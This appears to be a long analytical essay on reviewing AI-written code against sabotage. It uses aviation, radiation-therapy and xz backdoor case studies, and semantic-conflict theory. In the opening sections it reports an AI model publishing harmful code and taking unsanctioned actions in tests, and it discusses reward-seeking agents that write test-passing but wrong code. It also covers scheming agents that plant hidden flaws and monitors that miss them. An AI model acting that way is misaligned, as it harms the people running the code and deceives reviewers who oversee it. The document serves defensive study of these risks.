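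These results look more like a model continuing what it had started than one carrying out a plan. A hidden aim should not fade and return with the timing of a reminder, though a schemer might obey a fresh reminder to avoid suspicion. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise, and no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. The package was harmful code that ran on other people's computers, but the model published it to finish the exercise and had no use for a flaw that would remain afterwards.

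The evidence about motive has limits because Anthropic was investigating its own model and relied mostly on the model's written reasoning, which may leave things out. The model also admitted possible harm more often when researchers told it that its answer was private (27% of the time, against 13%). Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently.

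In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. In a later simulation of the malicious-package case, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

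These cases offer lessons for a company whether or not scheming is realistic. An agent may follow an instruction, such as one to leave the access-control service alone, less reliably as a long session goes on, so a technical limit is safer. Reviewers should also be careful about trusting an agent's explanations. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors would have missed the malicious package because the model's reasoning would have led them to treat everything as simulated.

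### Wanting to pass review

The agents at OpenAI seemed to care about how they would be scored. Reinforcement learning may encourage this, because a grader scores a model's attempts at a task and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developer hopes the model will learn to do the task well, but it may learn to aim for a high score instead.

Højmark and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a project of Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. One run without safety training can't establish how a finished product would behave,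 but the trend suggests that reinforcement learning can itself produce reward-seeking.

When a coding agent is at work, a reviewer takes the place of the grader. Suppose the company asks a reward-seeking agent to fix how the date library handles time zones. If the honest fix is difficult, the agent might write code that gives the right answers in the tests and wrong ones elsewhere, then say the job is finished. A scheming agent might submit a correct fix with a hidden flaw in it. Both would be deceiving the reviewer, but the reward-seeking agent wants only approval, while the scheming agent needs approval so that the flaw can take effect later.

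Reward-seeking and scheming agents therefore respond differently to better review. More thorough tests make cheating harder for the reward-seeking agent, and at some point an honest fix becomes the easiest way to pass. The scheming agent would still try to get its flaw past the tests. A reward-seeking agent also has no reason to add a flaw when correct code would pass just as easily, or to prefer the access-control service to the holiday calendar. Its bad code should be most common where checking is weakest. If the company rates software strictly by authority, the weakest checking will mostly be on software that can do little harm.

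Reward-seeking could still lead to scheming. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic named the spread of reward hacking, or gaming the score, as the main way it could foresee dangerous coherent goals arising in the near future. METR replied that such goals might also arise earlier in training, before reinforcement learning begins. If Anthropic is right, the trend Højmark and colleagues found is concerning even if none of the models they studied was scheming.

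### Evidence that would change minds

The sceptics would have to reconsider if somebody found a flaw in merged code that served no purpose in the agent's task. One such flaw could still be an accident or the work of someone who had hijacked the agent. The evidence would be much stronger if agents in separate sessions had left and concealed flaws that served the same end, and no prompt or outside material had suggested doing so. The laboratory equivalent would be sabotage that persisted across many unrelated tasks, even after researchers removed every hint of it from the scenario.

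People who plan for sabotage are harder to reassure, because a search for planted flaws would come up clean with either an honest agent or a skilful schemer. How much a clean search should count depends on the chance, *d*, that it would have found planted flaws if there were any. Finding nothing multiplies the odds of sabotage by 1 − *d*. A 5% suspicion of sabotage would fall to about 2.6% if *d* is 50%, and to about 0.5% if *d* is 90%.

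By this measure, the largest search so far provides little evidence about backdoors. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew of, but it was looking for models that had reached the internet. An agent would not have needed internet access to plant a flaw during an ordinary coding task. A more informative search would examine merged code and the models themselves. The searchers would first have to measure *d*, for example by trying to identify which of several models their colleagues had secretly trained to have a hidden aim.

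## Whether a module keeps the authority it was rated for

A module's rating can be correct when it is assigned and wrong a year later, even if nobody has edited the code. This is because a module's authority depends on its surroundings, including the programs that call it and the safeguards that restrain it. Modules that gained authority through changes in their surroundings contributed to fatal accidents with an airliner and a medical machine. The same kind of change put a saboteur's code inside the login service of some Linux systems.

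### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s. In some conditions, the engines tended to tip the nose further up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any action by the pilots.

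MCAS initially had little authority. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes an original design that worked only at higher speeds, in conditions that airliners rarely encounter, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a version of MCAS that also worked at those speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

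The new limit applied to each activation, not to the total. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) explains that each command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position. Whenever the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it could push the nose down again if its sensor still reported a high angle. A pilot who undid only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement would be 3 degrees out of balance after three rounds. Similarly, a $100 cap on each payment does little to protect an account if a program can make a payment every five seconds.

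Boeing's safety rating for MCAS did not reflect this power. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, states that Boeing rated unintended activation in normal flight as "major", the second lowest of four categories. The label meant the event was unlikely and might reduce the pilots' control, remove a backup or add to their workload. This rating allowed MCAS to rely on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. A higher rating would have required more protection.

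Boeing reconsidered the rating after the 2016 change. According to the NTSB, pilots tried the revised function in a simulator and Boeing left the rating at "major". But the simulator tests moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In a real aircraft, that fault would also make the control column shake, as a stall warning, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. Pilots would have to identify the stabiliser problem amid these other warnings.

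The rating also relied on pilots reacting quickly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes an assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds, during which the stabiliser would move a little over one degree. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". The rating was therefore open to doubt before MCAS was given more authority, and that change made the weakness worse.

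### An assessment of the wrong version

The panel found that Boeing had analysed failures using Revision C of the MCAS software's requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. This is consistent with the NTSB's account, because pilots had tried the new version in a simulator but nobody had updated the formal safety assessment. Boeing considered high-speed flight the critical case and concluded that adding low speeds didn't require updating the assessment. It had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would rebalance the aircraft each time.

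The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing had never assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. The analyses were spread across several documents, and Boeing had reused parts of the assessment for the previous 737 model without evaluating them enough. The panel wanted the analysis to follow the function from its inputs to its effects on the aircraft, though it did not insist on a separate document for each piece of control software.

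Certification of a modified aircraft concentrated on each change and the areas that the change affected. The angle-of-attack sensor was the same as on the previous model, and MCAS did not affect it, so it was overlooked. But MCAS depended on the sensor, and a wrong reading could now move the stabiliser. The sensor had gained authority without changing, as a date library does when the access-control service starts to use it. The panel recommended that assessments also cover areas "affecting a change", which amounts to applying the dependency rule to aircraft.

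### Who knew about the change

Some FAA staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the information did not reach everyone who needed it. According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the revision, while certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training said they did not. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range "on numerous occasions". The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments, and that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the expansion.

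On the day the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual. The official, unaware of the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

That June, Boeing's engineers came close to identifying the danger after MCAS worked against a test pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft. One engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

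On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed all 157 people on board. The crashes had other causes, including faulty assumptions about pilots and poor oversight, so an up-to-date rating alone might not have prevented them. But a higher rating would have required Boeing to justify relying on one sensor.

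### The reused software of the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

Models before the Therac-25 had hardware interlocks, devices that physically block a dangerous action whatever the software commands. Leveson writes in *Safeware* that the manufacturer, AECL, relied on the computer to control and monitor the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all of these protections. AECL also reused software from earlier machines. With fewer interlocks, the reused routines had more authority, because a faulty command that an interlock would have stopped could now reach a patient.

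*The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that an earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that investigators linked to the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, Texas. Hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 had limited the consequences, so a good safety record on that machine did not show that the software would be safe without the interlocks. Similarly, if a company removes a library's sandbox to make a program faster, it gives the library more authority, and a good record inside the sandbox gives little reason to trust the library outside it.

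AECL did not track the reuse well. Its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20. That emerged only after somebody found a bug in the Therac-20 related to one of the accidents. Hardware safeguards can also weaken without disappearing. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A company that counts such a backup as independent may be relying on one piece of software to restrain another.

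### A compression library in the login service

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, and other programs can use its library, liblzma. Judged by its purpose, liblzma would belong in a low tier. But in early 2024 it was also running inside the program that lets administrators log in to some Linux computers over a network.

OpenSSH's login program, sshd, doesn't normally need liblzma. But Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other Linux distributors had patched sshd to use libsystemd, a library from the software that starts and manages services on their systems. Libsystemd used liblzma, so the patched sshd loaded that compression library too whenever it started. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not patch sshd this way, so their login services did not depend on liblzma.

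The distributors had therefore given liblzma far more authority through a decision made outside the XZ Utils project. A reviewer could have read every line of XZ Utils and the original OpenSSH source code without finding any sign of the change. The same release of liblzma also had different levels of authority on different systems, so no single rating could have been right for all of them.

A contributor using the name Jia Tan exploited this. Jia Tan sent a first patch in October 2021, worked diligently on the project and eventually became a maintainer who could publish releases. The February and March 2024 releases contained a backdoor that could let the attacker run any command on an affected computer without logging in. Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both. Checking the signatures would have correctly identified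 Jia Tan as the publisher without revealing Jia Tan's intentions.

The backdoor was discovered largely by luck. Andres Freund, a software engineer, was measuring the performance of other software when he noticed that logins were using more computing power than they should. He warned Debian and other distributors on 28 March 2024, 33 days after the first backdoored release, and told the public the next day. By then, test versions of Debian and Fedora had included the backdoored library.

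The attack might have failed anyway. On 29 February a developer proposed that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that the change would apparently have defeated the attack once distributors adopted it. Removing an unnecessary dependency can stop a saboteur whom nobody suspects.

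### Accidents and expected promotions

Nobody at Boeing or AECL intended their software to cause harm when it gained authority. Whether an accidental flaw is in a module that someone later gives more authority is largely luck, whereas the xz attacker could choose a library that already ran with a lot of authority.

The xz attack is evidence that a hostile author can exploit a promotion that has already happened. It is weaker evidence that an author could plant a flaw in an unimportant module and wait for somebody to promote it, which is the worry for a company with a scheming agent. None of the three cases is a documented example of this. But the xz attacker spent more than two years on XZ Utils before publishing the backdoor, so at least one saboteur has been willing to wait.

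An agent that expected some modules to be promoted would need only a rough idea of which ones. Suppose the example company has 500 modules in its lowest tier and promotes ten of them each year. An accidental flaw in a random module then has a 2% chance of being promoted with it within a year. But programmers are much more likely to reuse a date library than a calendar page. If all ten promotions come from a group of 50 general-purpose utilities, a flaw in one of those has a 20% chance. The company's average promotion rate would therefore understate the danger from an author who could recognise which modules were likely to be reused.

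A coding agent might also cause the promotion, since agents often choose which libraries a program uses. The xz attacker contacted a Fedora developer to get the new release adopted. A company can't treat every such request as suspicious, because honest authors also want people to use their work. But it can require someone other than the module's author to approve the promotion.

A promoted module can be dangerous even if it contains no coding errors. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual in involving coding errors, and that most computer-related accidents arise from mistakes in the software's requirements. Suppose the date library returns the last date it can represent whenever it receives an unreadable timestamp. On the calendar page, this produces an obviously wrong entry, but in the access-control service it could give a contractor access for centuries. An honest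 programmer might have chosen this behaviour for the calendar, and so might a scheming agent that expected the library to be promoted. Reviewers could not tell which, but they would only have to recognise that the behaviour was unacceptable in the access-control service.

### Ratings tied to a version and a place

A rating such as "date library: lowest tier" omits the information needed to detect a promotion. A more useful record would name the library's exact version, the program that uses it and the tier that applies there. If the rating covered only the library's use in the calendar page, the access-control service could not inherit it. The build system could refuse to include the library in the service until somebody had rated that version for use there.

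The company should attach the rating to a cryptographic fingerprint, a short value computed from the software's contents that changes if anybody alters them. Version numbers are not reliable enough for this. When Debian withdrew the backdoored release of XZ Utils, it published the older code as version "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1". A tool that read only the first number would have misidentified the replacement as the backdoored release.

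This can work even when modules change routinely. After an ordinary review, a new version of the date library could keep its low rating for the calendar page if the change gave it no new powers. The access-control service would keep using the last deeply reviewed version of the library until reviewers had examined the changes.

The record should also state the rating's assumptions. For the date library, these might be that it runs in a sandbox and that nobody uses its output to decide who gets access. AECL's decision to leave out interlocks would have contradicted such an assumption. Boeing recorded its assumptions, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that it kept them in separate sheets, with no obvious way to check that they remained valid as the design changed. A company could avoid that by storing each assumption next to the setting it depends on, so that anyone who turned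 off the sandbox would also have to reopen the rating.

### Review before promotion

Before the access-control service starts using the date library, reviewers should examine the whole library at the depth that the service requires. If they read only the latest change, they would miss a flaw that entered the library while it was in the lowest tier. If the library had 2,000 lines and reviewers could examine 200 lines an hour, the review would take ten hours. That is a fifth of the company's daily review capacity, which the company could spare for an occasional promotion.

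Engineers re-evaluate reused functions in a similar way under the military safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*. In a briefing on the standard, Smith advises engineers who place an older function in a larger combination of systems to examine both its functional and its physical interfaces for ways it could contribute to an accident there. For the date library, the functional interface is what the service does with the dates, and the nearest equivalent of the physical interface is the memory and permissions the library shares with the service.

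Re-evaluation achieves little if reviewers keep the assumptions behind the old rating. Boeing tried the more powerful MCAS in a simulator and reached the same conclusion as before. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft until shown otherwise, and preparing a new hazard assessment for each new function. For code, this would mean starting each changed module at the top tier, whatever its old rating, and requiring evidence to lower it.

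The company can also limit the new authority after a promotion. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high angle they detect. It also capped the movement MCAS can command so that pilots always keep enough control. The Technical Advisory Board (2022), a panel of experts who had not worked on the original certification, accepted an integrated safety assessment that examined the software as a whole. The assessment was dated August 2020, more than four years after the redesign. Although the two crashes had already drawn intense scrutiny to the software, Boeing and the FAA found another, extremely unlikely fault in the flight control computers while reviewing the assessment. The fault would have required prompt action by the pilots, so Boeing added a monitor to catch it.

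Such rules can be slow to change. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that FAA guidance did not adequately address adding new technology to existing aircraft models. The inspector general recommended updating the rule on modified aircraft, and the office's website lists the recommendation as open. A company can change its own review rules much more easily than regulators can change a rule that several countries share.

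### Ratings that expire

Some promotions will go unnoticed, so the company could give every rating an expiry date. Once a rating expired, the module would count as top-tier until somebody confirmed where it was running and what it could do there. Forgetting to renew a rating would then waste reviewers' time rather than expose the company to a hidden risk.

Suppose the company has 2,000 modules and each rating lasts a year, so it renews eight ratings every working day. If most of the information were collected automatically and each renewal took 15 minutes, renewals would use two of the reviewers' 50 hours a day. An unnoticed promotion would last six months on average before renewal exposed it. Monthly renewal would reduce that average to about two weeks but take 24 hours of reviewers' time a day, almost half the company's capacity.

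Expiry is better suited to slow accidents than to active sabotage. Almost a year passed between the MCAS redesign and the aircraft's certification, and another 19 months before the first crash, so annual checks would have given reviewers at least two chances to ask about the new limit. The backdoor in XZ Utils was public for only 33 days before Freund reported it. Against an attacker who acts that fast, annual expiry would help only if an earlier renewal had revealed that liblzma was part of the login service. The company should also randomize the renewal dates so that nobody can rely on a long gap between checks.

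### Noticing a promotion

All these remedies except expiry depend on somebody noticing that a promotion has happened or is about to happen. That is difficult because the evidence is usually somewhere other than the module, and its location depends on how the module gained authority:

| How authority increases | Example | Where the company could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A more powerful program starts using the module | The access-control service imports the date library | The list of dependencies in each build |
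| Another organisation connects the module to a powerful program | Linux distributors link liblzma to the login service | The libraries that the running program has loaded |
| Somebody removes a safeguard | AECL leaves out hardware interlocks | The assumptions recorded with the rating |
| Somebody raises a limit | Boeing changes 0.6 degrees to 2.5 | The setting or requirement that contains the limit |
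| People use the output for more serious decisions | A security team uses the holiday calendar to decide whose door badges work | Often nowhere |

New imports are the easiest to detect. At each build, the company could apply the dependency rule to its list of modules and stop the build if any module's required rating was higher than its recorded one. This check has to cover indirect dependencies, since the login program did not import liblzma directly.

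The check should also use the software the company actually runs. A dependency list made from OpenSSH's published source code would have omitted liblzma, but a list of the libraries loaded by the login program on a Debian server would have included it. Companies that install software from outside suppliers need the second kind of list because a supplier may have made changes that the original developers don't know about.

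Automatic checks also don't depend on people to decide what counts as a new use. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. But the tanker's version used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation. People may also have reasons to avoid calling something new. In a 2013 email quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing employee warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers report every functional change early, whatever its preliminary hazard rating. A company could require programmers to report every increase in a module's authority to the people who keep the ratings, even if the programmers consider it trivial.

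A dependency list won't show that the security team has started to rely on the holiday calendar. The team might copy the calendar's data into its badge system every night without linking the two programs' code. The company could make this kind of gain in authority easier to notice by having its most powerful systems accept data only from approved sources. Someone would then have to request approval for the calendar before the badge system could read it, and the company could rate the calendar again at that point. This would still miss a guard who checks the calendar and unlocks the door by hand, because no system would record the connection.

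## Whether harm can be judged one change at a time

Two changes that reviewers were right to approve can do harm together. Suppose the report generator also keeps past reports on a web page, where managers can open them. A finance manager wants to compare sales with staff costs, so one programmer adds each salesperson's salary to the sales report. Meanwhile, the company wants its suppliers to see how their products are selling, so another programmer lets guest accounts open reports. Neither programmer knows about the other's work.

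| Version of the report generator | What managers can see | What guests can see |
|---|---|---|
| Before either change | Sales | Nothing |
| With the salary change only | Sales and salaries | Nothing |
| With the guest change only | Sales | Sales |
| With both changes | Sales and salaries | Sales and salaries |

The reviewer of the change that adds salaries to the reports confirms that only managers can open them. The reviewer of the change that gives suppliers guest access confirms that the reports contain only sales figures, which suppliers are allowed to see. Both approvals are correct, but once both changes merge, any supplier can look up the sales staff's pay. More careful reviews would not help, because neither version the reviewers examined contains the leak.

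If the salary change had merged first, the second reviewer could have opened a current report and noticed the salaries. But the reviewer would have had to examine the whole program with the guest change applied, because the changed lines show only that guests may open reports. The reviewer would also have needed an up-to-date copy of the program, which is less likely when AI agents are submitting many changes in parallel.

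### Merging without a conflict

Programmers usually combine parallel work with a version-control tool such as Git, which by default compares lines of text. *MergirafSemi* (2026) explains that such tools treat edits to different lines as independent, even when both affect the same part of the program. *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools* (2024) gives the example of a programmer who renames the function `mult` to `multiply` while a colleague adds a line elsewhere that calls `mult`. Git merges the two changes without reporting a conflict, and the program now calls a function that doesn't exist.

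That mistake is easy to notice because the program will fail to build or will crash. Other combinations cause no error. *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM* (2025), which is about using AI-written tests to find such cases, gives an example in which one programmer adds a step that reduces multiple spaces to one, and another adds a later step that deletes repeated words. Each step works alone. In the merged program, deleting a word can leave two spaces side by side, and the step that would have reduced them to one has already run.

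Researchers call these cases semantic conflicts. *RefFilter* (2025) defines them as independently correct changes that produce unintended behaviour when combined. Because a developer's intentions are hard to determine, researchers look for "interference" instead. Two changes interfere if the merged program fails to preserve behaviour that either change established, or behaviour that neither change altered. The salary leak qualifies, because the guest change alone would have shown guests only sales. But if the first programmer had added last year's sales instead of salaries, the changes would still have interfered, without doing any harm. A tool that detects interference can therefore show the company that two changes interact, but not whether the interaction is harmful.

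Such tools also make many mistakes. Lira and Santos (2025), in *The Effect of Pointer Analysis on Semantic Conflict Detection*, tested the same detector with and without pointer analysis, which works out what data each variable may refer to. Pointer analysis greatly reduced false alarms but made the detector miss many more real conflicts. A company worried about sabotage would probably prefer the version without pointer analysis, though its reviewers would then have to spend time dismissing the extra false alarms.

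### Properties of one run and of many

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides a precise way to describe what the two reviewers could and couldn't establish. It represents each possible run of a system as a trace, a sequence of states, and the system as the set *T* of all its traces. A trace property is a set *P* of acceptable traces, and the system has the property if *T* ⊆ *P*. "No guest ever opens a report that contains a salary" is a trace property, because a single run is enough to prove a violation.

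Merging can break even a property this simple. Let *T*₁ be the traces of the version with the salary change and *T*₂ those of the version with the guest change. Both sets are within *P*, so any program whose traces are all in *T*₁ ∪ *T*₂ also satisfies *P*. But in the merged program a guest can open a report with salaries in it, and that trace is in neither set.

Some leaks cannot be identified from a single run. Suppose the guest page shows no salaries but lists the sales staff in order of pay. The output of any one run looks like a harmless list of names, but a guest who knows how the page sorts them can tell who earns more. To rule this out, the company could require that salaries never affect what guests see. Testing this requires someone to compare runs by changing a salary, keeping everything else the same and checking whether the guest page changes.

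This requirement is a form of noninterference, which prohibits secret inputs from affecting what unauthorised people observe. (The name does not refer to interference between code changes.) Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements hyperproperties. A hyperproperty *H* is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its whole set of traces *T*, and a system satisfies *H* if *T* ∈ *H*. Every information-flow policy they investigated was a hyperproperty that no trace property could express.

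The distinction matters for changes that only remove behaviour, which reviewers might assume are safe. Such a change can't break a trace property, because the remaining traces were already acceptable, but it can break a hyperproperty. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so seeing a 1 doesn't prove that the secret is 1. If a programmer removes the first two options, every output reveals the secret. Deleting code that never runs is still safe, because it removes no behaviour.

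### When secure parts form an insecure whole

Researchers encountered a related problem when building secure systems from separately verified parts. In *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) note that in practice people verify only the "security relevant" portions of a system. A company with review tiers does much the same. Brackin and colleagues give an example in which somebody could combine what two secure parts reveal and learn something that neither reveals alone.

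Two systems, A and B, each count the secret messages they send and receive. When a system stops, it publicly announces whether its count is odd or even. On its own, this announcement reveals nothing about the messages users sent in, because the system also sends secret messages of its own at unpredictable times, and one extra message would reverse the announcement.

Now suppose an engineer connects A and B so that each receives the other's secret messages and both stop together. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If they exchange three messages and no user sends anything, both announce "odd". If a user also sends one message to A, A announces "even" and B announces "odd". Anyone who hears both announcements can tell that somebody sent a secret message.

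*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stronger guarantee, restrictiveness, which systems keep when they are connected. Roughly, a secret input must not change anything inside the system that affects its later public behaviour. A and B are not restrictive, because each secret message changes the count that the announcement depends on. Their own unpredictable messages hid this until the connection let an observer compare the counts.

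Whether weaker guarantees survive depends on how the systems are connected. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that they generally hold when two systems run side by side, or when one passes its output to another with the same guarantee. They can fail when there is feedback, meaning each system's output affects the other. In McLean's example, two systems each display a notice half the time, whatever secret input they receive, so neither leaks anything alone. When they are connected with feedback, both notices appear together a quarter of the time if there is no secret input, but never if there is a large amount of it. Someone who controls the secret input could use this difference to leak about a sixth of a bit per message. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, later proved that noninterference survives connections without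 feedback and gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback.

### What the theorems imply for reviewers

These theorems are about whole systems that exchange messages through defined channels. Two edits to the same program have no such boundary between them, since both can use the same variables and files. The reassuring results therefore don't apply to ordinary changes unless the company has divided its software into parts with strict limits on how they communicate. The discouraging results still matter for code review, because they show that a system can leak secrets even if every part has been reviewed perfectly.

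The theorems don't show how often this happens. Most pairs of changes probably don't interact harmfully, and reviewing changes individually still catches flaws that are visible in a single change. The theorems also don't imply that every property requires checking the whole system. Some guarantees about individual parts still hold for the combined system, and a company can design its software around those.

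For example, the company could attach a "managers only" label to every salary and make the report page refuse to show labelled data to guests. The reviewer of the salary change would check that the new column kept its label, and the reviewer of the guest change would check that the page still enforced labels. If both reviewers were right, the merged program would not show salaries to guests, even if the reviewers never spoke. Biba's integrity levels work similarly, because each program can follow the rules without knowing what every other program does.

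The drawback is that labels spread. A total that includes salaries would need the label too, and so would a list sorted by pay. Guests might lose access to harmless company-wide figures until somebody approved an exception, and each exception would need close review.

### Splitting cash deposits

US banking law also covers acts that look less important separately than together. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer with $12,000 could try to avoid a report by making two deposits of $6,000. The eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. Deposits at different branches count towards the same total, and the bank doesn't need to know why the customer made two deposits.

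Splitting a sum over several days would avoid the daily total, but doing this deliberately is also a crime. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, says that "structuring" covers transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the report. U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a penalty of up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Purpose is hard to infer from the amounts alone. If a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday, FFIEC advises the bank to look into the customer's history and the nature of the transactions rather than assume structuring.

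A company could borrow the practice of assessing changes together, whatever the intent behind them. The ban on structuring is a less useful model, because the threat of prison would not deter an AI agent and the salary leak would need the same repair whether it was accidental or planned. Evidence of a plan would still matter when the company decided whether to keep using the agent.

Banks add up transactions by customer, but adding up changes by author would not have caught the salary leak, because two honest programmers caused it. The company could count all sessions of one AI model as a single author, which seems prudent after separate agents cooperated in the Hugging Face break-in. But if that model wrote 90% of the company's code, almost all changes would be grouped together.

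The US Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). That could keep many honest customers from being reported. A similar allowance for long-standing contributors would have helped the XZ Utils attacker.

The comparison fails because the harm from code changes doesn't add up the way deposits do. Two deposits of $6,000 always make $12,000, so a bank can compare the total with a threshold. The salary change and the guest change each do no harm alone, but together they expose everyone's pay. A hundred clumsy changes to the calendar page, however, might never do anything worse than confuse people about their holidays. A company that added up its changes' risk scores would learn little about how those changes interact.

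Reviewers can't check every combination either. A day's 1,000 changes form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Examining the software that results from all 1,000 changes is much more practical.

### Rules checked after every merge

An automatic test could log in as a guest after each merge, open every report and fail if it found a salary. Each of the two changes would pass this test on its own, so the test has to run on the merged code. The result would be the same whether the leak came from one change or twenty, and whether or not the authors were honest. For any property the test fully covers, a scheming agent would therefore gain nothing by spreading harm over several changes.

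The main drawback is the computing time. If running all the company's tests took 20 minutes, running them after each of 1,000 daily merges would use 333 machine-hours a day. Running them after every 50 merges would use less than seven. When a batch failed, the company could find the change that triggered the failure by repeatedly halving the batch, which would take about six more runs. If two changes caused the failure together, this search would identify only the one that merged later, so the company should look at both before deciding which to undo.

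Checking noninterference takes more work. A test could generate the guest page twice with different salaries and compare the results. This would catch the list sorted by pay, but it would cover only the salaries tested. The usual way to cover every case is self-composition, which *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes as analysing a combined system with a separate copy of the program's variables for each run. If a program has a million possible states, two copies have up to a trillion combinations. A formal proof may avoid checking each one, but somebody has to make sure the proof still holds after each merge.

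Some secrecy properties are even harder to check. Generalized noninterference, which applies to systems that behave unpredictably, requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public behaviour of the other. Comparing two copies can't establish that the third run exists. Writing down such a requirement also takes a specialised language. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) surveys several, including HyperLTL, whose formulas can refer to more than one run at a time. Few companies have staff who know these languages, so most would have to rely on tests for this kind of property.

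### Review of the accumulated difference

Before each release, reviewers could compare the new code with the version they last examined as a whole. The salary column and the guest access would appear in the same comparison, so a reviewer would have a good chance of connecting them. The comparison would usually be shorter than the individual changes combined, because later edits often replace earlier ones.

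The example company already spends 150 hours a week on deep review of its two most powerful programs. If a weekly review of their accumulated changes took a fifth as long, it would use another 30 of the reviewers' 250 hours. The reviewers would not have enough time to extend this to all 5,000 changes a week. The report generator is in the middle tier, so the company might review its accumulated changes once a month, or sooner if the program gained new readers or access to new data.

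Comparing one release with the last can miss a harmful combination of changes made months apart, just as a bank's daily totals miss deposits split across days. If the salary column went out in March and the guest access in June, a comparison with May's release would show only the guest access. The company could compare June's code with a version from the previous year, but reviewers would have more to read. At some point it would be simpler to review the whole module again, as the company would before a promotion.

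### Ratings for groups of changes

The company could also rate related changes together, based on the authority the program will have once they all merge. The report generator used to show sales figures to managers, but after both changes it can show salaries to outsiders. That would justify a deep review of the pair, even if each change alone belonged in the middle tier.

It is hard to decide which changes are related. Grouping changes by module would work in this case, but it would miss the leak if the guest access came from a change to the access-control service. Grouping them by dependency would catch more of these cases, but in a codebase with a large core of mutually dependent files, it would put a large share of the changes in a single group.

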